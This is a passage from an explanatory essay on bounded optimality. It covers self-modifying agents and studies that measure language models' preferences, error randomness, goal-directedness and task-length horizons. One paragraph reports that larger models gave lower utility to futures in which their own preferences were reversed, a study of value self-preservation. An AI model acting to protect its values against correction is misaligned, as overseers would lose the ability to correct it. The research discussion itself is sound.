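$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss grows exponentially because the agent gives distant disasters little weight when it makes its early choices, but suffers their full effect when they arrive. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that always choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. If such an agent's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), a limit that doesn't grow. The table compares the two cases for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

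| Step | Largest loss with imperfect choice | Largest loss with a slightly wrong utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 31 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 51 | 1.94 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) | 0.2 |

The agent with the wrong utility function always makes the best choices by its own standards, so it never modifies itself into something it would consider worse, but the agent that chooses imperfectly might. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, which not every such agent will reach. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human can step in to correct it.

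A simple example proves that the bound is nearly exact. An agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and at each step it replaces its policy with the next one in a series. With the values in the table, the policies choose the good action for the first 66 steps and the bad action at every step after that. Discounted to the start, everything after step 66 is worth less than 0.01, so the agent still counts as an ε-optimizer.

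A fixed program that counted to 66 and then switched to the bad action would earn the same, so this pattern doesn't require self-modification. The paper's comparison gives a different result because Tětek and colleagues treat an agent that can't modify itself as staying within ε of the best in every situation it could reach. If an agent can rewrite itself, a good start doesn't guarantee that its later versions will stay this close.

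### Bounded-optimal or merely error-prone

The agent in the two-action example is not bounded-optimal on any ordinary machine, because a machine that can run through a series of policies can also run the program "always choose the good action", which is simpler and scores higher. The definition of an ε-optimizer limits the size of the agent's errors without specifying a machine or a reason for the errors. Conversely, a bounded-optimal program on a weak machine need not be an ε-optimizer for any small ε. Tětek and colleagues' result is therefore about error-prone agents, and it applies to bounded-optimal agents only where the best program makes this kind of error.

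Bounded optimality provides a modest guarantee against harmful self-modification. If a program can rewrite itself while running, its score under Definition 6 covers everything that follows, including what the rewritten versions do. The best program therefore makes a harmful rewrite only if avoiding it would lower the score by more. But this protects the designer's score, and the agent keeps its own goal only if doing so helps that score.

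Avoiding a harmful rewrite can lower an agent's score more than the rewrite would. Suppose that, in the two-action example, the agent could prevent the switch at step 67 only by checking every proposed change to itself, and that each check reduced its reward by 0.002. With γ = 0.9, checking forever would lower the discounted score by 0.02, while the switch lowers it by less than 0.01. The bounded-optimal program, judged by discounted score, therefore doesn't check and deteriorates, earning nothing after the first 66 steps.

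Randomness could produce a similar result. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying self-modification in the information-theoretic model of Ortega and colleagues, where an agent is penalized for precision and so takes every habitual action with some probability. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent with α = 1 is equally inclined by habit to keep its goal or to destroy it, and destroying it is 10 units worse. The chance that it destroys its goal is about 1 in 22,000 at any one step, and more than a third over 10,000 steps. If the designer also penalizes precision, a program that never took this risk would score lower.

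Both results depend on what the designer's score counts. In the example with the checks, a designer who valued each of the first 1,000 steps equally would lose 934 points by leaving out the checks and 2 points by including them. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers often discount the future only because the long term is too hard to compute. The program that does best on such a discounted score may be far from what the designer wants.

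## What measurements of trained networks show

Russell and Subramanian could prove which program was best for a simple mail sorter, but nobody can do that for a modern neural network. Researchers can instead train networks of different sizes on known tasks and measure how they behave. To relate those measurements to bounded optimality, we have to decide which part of a trained network counts as the machine and which as the program.

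### Machine and program in deep learning

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, which training adjusts. A large language model is a network, usually with billions of weights, that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The terms of Definition 6 have rough counterparts in such a network.

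| Definition 6 | Trained network | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Network size and the computation allowed per answer | Some models decide how long to reason within a budget |
| Program | Weights | Instructions in the input also change behaviour |
| Environments | Training data and tasks | Users bring other tasks |
| Designer's utility function | Score used in training | It may differ from what the developers wanted |
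| Search for the best program | Gradient descent | It may miss the best weights |

A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, too many to try. Gradient descent instead calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score on a batch of examples, moves every weight slightly in the better direction, and repeats. Because it makes only small changes, it can get stuck at a setting much worse than the best one. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps.

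A network may make a mistake because no setting of its weights avoids it without losing more elsewhere, or because training missed a better setting. The network could be bounded-optimal only in the first case, but the mistake looks the same in both.

### Limits chosen after the fact

Any program is bounded-optimal under some choice of limits. Suppose a chess program needlessly loses its queen in every tenth game. On an imaginary machine that can run only this program, no program does better, so it satisfies Definition 6.

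Cognitive scientists face this problem when they use bounded optimality to explain human thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental strategy for a brain B in an environment E roughly as

$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \big)$$

Here $H_B$ is the set of strategies the brain can carry out, and the cost term covers the time and mental resources a strategy uses. The researcher describes the problem people have to solve, proposes which mental operations are available and how much of these resources each uses, and derives the best strategy. She then tests the strategy's predictions in experiments and revises her assumptions if the predictions fail. But if she may revise the limits freely, she can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In a commentary published with the article,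 Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint".

Lieder and Griffiths reply that assumed limits must be "empirically grounded or empirically tested", though they agree that identifying people's limits is a bottleneck. They also suggest that assuming bounded optimality can help researchers infer those limits. This method is reasonable, but researchers who use it can't then treat the same data as evidence that people are bounded-optimal.

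When researchers fix the limits beforehand, the method can show that people perform below the optimum. In a common experiment, people earn points for correctly judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. A model gives the best moment to stop looking and answer. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people gather too much evidence by this standard.

Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* describes a similar test with bets. In one version, considering a payoff costs the equivalent of one cent, and no payoff exceeds 25 cents. An algorithm that searched for good strategies found the strategy of checking only what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and taking the first bet that pays about 16 cents or more. People used this strategy very often in environments where it was best. Across several environments, though, their decisions were on average at most 88 per cent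 as resource-rational as they could have been.

A researcher can look up how many weights a neural network has and how large its computing budget is. But she can't calculate a figure like Lieder's 88 per cent, because she doesn't know which weight values would score best.

### Memorizing and generalizing

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, applied an approach close to resource-rational analysis to small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They studied in-context learning, in which a network learns a pattern from its input without changing its weights. In one task, the input is a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn, and the network predicts the colour of the next ball. The training examples all come from a fixed set of D urns.

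Two strategies work well. A memorizing predictor stores the contents of all D urns and calculates how likely each one is to be the source of the balls. A generalizing predictor allows for any mixture of colours and bases its prediction on the balls drawn so far. Suppose D is two, with 90 per cent red balls in one urn and 20 per cent in the other, and the draws so far are red, red, blue. The memorizing predictor gives the first urn a probability of about 0.72 and predicts red with probability 0.70. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each colour, which gives 3 red and 2 blue, and predicts red with probability 0.60.

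The memorizing predictor is almost always more accurate on the training urns, yet networks trained on many urns behaved like the generalizing predictor. Networks trained on a moderate number of urns generalized at first and switched to memorizing after more training. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained to fit linear relationships or classify items.

Their explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. After N training steps, the log odds that the network memorizes are

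$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

ΔL is how much accuracy memorizing gains on the training tasks, and $\Delta K^\beta$ is the penalty for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants α, β and γ describe how the network learns. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence for memorizing, and the network generalizes. As N grows, that evidence builds up until it exceeds the penalty.

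The formula also predicts when the switch happens. If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty makes the switch come four times as late. Adding urns increases the penalty and reduces the benefit of memorizing, so the delay grows faster than the number of urns. The experiments largely confirmed this, though the last switches came later than predicted.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to the networks' predictions in some conditions and tested the formula in others. Across experiments with different network widths, input lengths and task sizes, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance on average in the linear task, agreed with the networks 92 per cent of the time in classification, and had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with them in the urn task. This partly answers the worry about adjustable limits. Although the strength of the complexity penalty is fitted after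 the fact, the formula also predicted conditions left out of the fit, which it would not do if the penalty were flexible enough to explain anything.

However, the penalty describes which programs gradient descent finds first, not a limit on the machine in Russell and Subramanian's sense. A network that later learns to memorize the urns could have run that program from the start. If the designer scores the network on the training urns, it was below the bounded optimum while it was generalizing and further training brought it closer, but the same training made it worse if she scores it on new urns.

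Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted complexity penalty fell as width increased. In these tasks, a larger network was therefore more likely to learn a strategy suited only to the situations it had trained on. Property (b), planning in situations the agent has not met before, involves more complicated behaviour than guessing colours, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger network contains a more general method.

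### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

The theoretical arguments do not establish how strong the pressure towards consistent preferences is. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards the first or second.

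From the answers they estimated the probability that a model prefers x to y, and fitted a utility to each outcome with some random variation around it:

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the ratio d/s into a probability. If μ is 1 for the parrot and 0 for a bicycle, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

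As models became larger, the fit improved and circular preferences became rarer. In the largest models, the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. The foraging animal with three detectors, whose program is bounded-optimal, would produce one for about 6 per cent of random sets of three sites.

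This is good evidence that stated preferences become more consistent with scale, as property (a) would suggest, but weaker evidence for property (e), the absence of exploitable losses. There are more than 20 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500. Even if only one in a thousand formed a cycle, a dealer could exploit about 20,000 of them.

In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, as expected-utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, whereas a perfect maximizer would always name it.

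In one experiment, however, when models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, the larger models' answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better, and an exponential curve worse, than the smaller models' did. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls quickly at first and more slowly later, so an agent's choices can reverse as time passes, which never happens under exponential discounting. For example, an agent that divides a reward by 1 + 0.05t, where t is the delay in months, values $1,500 in a year at about $938, so it prefers $1,000 now. But it prefers $1,500 in three years to $1,000 in two, because these are worth $536 and $455. A dealer could charge it to swap the $1,000 for the $1,500, then charge it again two years later, when the same rule makes it want to swap back.

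Mazeika and colleagues also tested something close to properties (c) and (d). In 20 scenarios where an earlier state made a good or bad final outcome more or less likely, larger models tended more to value the earlier state according to the outcomes it could lead to. They also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed. Larger models were less favourable to gaining power through coercion, while a moderate preference for non-coercive power didn't change with scale. These results come from questions about imagined outcomes, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

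Consistency also takes few resources in this set-up. The model must reply with a single letter, so it can do little calculation, and storing one number per outcome takes far less memory than storing a separate choice for every pair. Mazeika and colleagues found signs of such numbers inside the networks. A simple formula applied to a network's internal activity could predict the fitted utilities, and its predictions improved with scale. A program with limited resources might well be consistent where consistency saves memory and still contradict itself on questions that take a long calculation.

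### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times in most experiments, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when all the error is random.

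The measure can behave in unexpected ways, for example on a multiple-choice question whose right answer is A. The table uses squared error, one of three versions Hägele and colleagues tried. All three gave similar overall results.

| Answers over many attempts | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
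| A 90%, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| A 90%, the others equally | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

A model that is right nine times in ten is far more reliable than one that guesses, but it has higher error-incoherence. Whether its rare errors are all the same hardly affects the measure, so a system that pursued one particular unwanted goal in a tenth of its runs would look almost entirely incoherent. High error-incoherence therefore rules out that a model always pursues the wrong goal, but not that it sometimes does.

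Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. Errors were more random on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Much of this may be because models reason longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each model's answers to the same question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the rest, but their errors were considerably more random.

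This suggests that reasoning models don't always use computation where it helps. If two attempts are equally likely to succeed and each second of thinking lowers the score, the shorter one is better. Several 2025 studies cited by Hägele and colleagues found that extended reasoning can make performance worse. But giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy, and it made the errors of every model except Sonnet 4 slightly less random. A long attempt may also be long because the model went wrong early and was trying to recover, so cutting it short would not necessarily help.

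The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, the random share of their errors fell on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest group, that share stayed constant or rose, though this trend was noisy. Accuracy improved in every group, so the larger models made fewer errors even where a greater share of those errors was random.

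In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks did better overall, but bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. This is some evidence against the idea that capable networks automatically become efficient maximizers, although these networks were only copying the optimizer's steps.

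When several answers from o4-mini were averaged in a test, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. But each answer takes more computation. For the model that answers A 90 per cent of the time and B otherwise, if each answer lowers the score by 0.005, the best number to average is six, which reduces the variance from 0.18 to 0.03. Bias² is still 0.02, so 60 per cent of the remaining error is random. A high share of random error therefore doesn't prove that a system is badly designed, because it can result from the best use of limited computing power. Hägele and colleagues add that an agent acting in the world often can't use averaging, because it can't undo an action and try again.

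They expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe that training rewarded what the developers wanted. They make an exception for cases where training rewards the wrong thing, because a more capable model may then get better at achieving it, and the remaining error will be mostly systematic. In terms of Definition 6, better programs don't correct a mistake in the designer's utility function.

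### How fully models use their abilities

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these with a score that resembles bounded optimality:

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

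Here $R_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the average result of the best policy at the model's level of ability. For example, if random choices build a 15 cm tower on average, the model builds one of 16.5 cm, and full use of its abilities would build one of 17 cm, the model scores 0.75. A weak model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

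The tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. Repeated measurements matter when blocks are similar in height. A model that measured an 8 cm and an 8.5 cm block once each would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time, compared with about 4 per cent of the time if it measured each 16 times.

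To estimate ability, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to report a block's height. They recorded its errors and simulated how good its towers would be if it measured as carefully when building. They did the same for other skills, such as thinking of possible arrangements and carrying out a plan. The study covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, available in March and April 2025.

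Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. Most models fell clearly short of full goal-directedness when they had to gather information, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. These two also scored very high for goal-directedness on a planning and building task, despite performing it imperfectly, because they used the skills they had. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

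A model that measures too little is not bounded-optimal by the score, because it is capable of a better policy. But the score doesn't subtract anything for time spent measuring, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If so, stopping early might be the best policy by the score used in training. Testing that explanation would require knowing how strongly training rewarded brevity, rather than picking whatever reward makes the models look optimal.

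The study also compares the model only with a version of itself that combines its existing skills better, whereas Definition 6 considers every program the network could run, including ones with better skills. A model could therefore score 1 and still be far below the bounded optimum. The study left out models trained to reason at length because they often invented the environment's responses, so its results are a poor guide to how newer systems behave.

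### Long tasks without near-perfect reliability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It does not measure how long the system itself takes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts every task about eight times, and a fitted curve relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human completion time.

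The horizon has grown quickly. METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that it was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later found that its modelling had overstated recent values by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

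METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent horizon of five hours and an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. If its chance of success follows the kind of curve METR fits, it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take humans about a minute and a half or less, but it completes a fifth of the tasks that take them 25 hours. A system can therefore do a lot of long, difficult work while being far from dependable.

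The horizons show that systems can get better at long tasks without first becoming perfectly rational. They don't show whether a system finishes those tasks by rarely making mistakes or by repairing them, or whether it plans in the sense of property (b).

The tasks are mostly software and research problems. METR cautions in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task, so a five-hour horizon in programming does not imply the same horizon in other domains.

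### Different meanings of consistency

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more consistent preferences, while Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors on hard questions are sometimes more random. Both findings can be true of the same model, since it can consistently prefer one outcome and still fail in a different way each time it tries to achieve it. The methods also widen the difference between the findings. Mazeika and colleagues combine many answers before fitting a utility function, which averages out much of the randomness that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure.

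A model's time horizon can also lengthen while a larger share of its error becomes random. If its failure rate on a task falls from 50 to 10 per cent while the random share of its error rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the model has become more capable and, by Hägele and colleagues' measure, more incoherent. Accident risk depends on how often the system fails and how much harm each failure does, and error-incoherence measures neither.

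The studies all show that models can improve a great deal without becoming consistent in every respect. Even the models with the most consistent stated preferences often chose something other than their highest-ranked option, and models that could measure blocks accurately did not always do so. These results fit limited agents better than perfect maximizers, but they would also fit badly trained networks.

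To tell these apart, a researcher would have to compare a network with the best program its machine could run, and none of the studies does this. Mazeika and colleagues compare a model's answers with each other, and Hägele and colleagues compare them with the right answer, which may be impossible to produce with any setting of the weights. Wurgaft and colleagues come closer, because they know the tasks exactly and can calculate the ideal predictions, but they compare only two strategies rather than all the programs their networks could run.

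A direct test is possible for very small networks. A network with 20 weights, each limited to two values, has 1,048,576 possible settings. A computer could score every one on a known task, find the best, and check how close ordinary training comes to it. It could also check whether the best setting has circular preferences or makes systematic mistakes, and how that changes as the network grows. With 60 such weights there are more than a billion billion settings, so the method would become impractical for networks far smaller than those in any of these studies.
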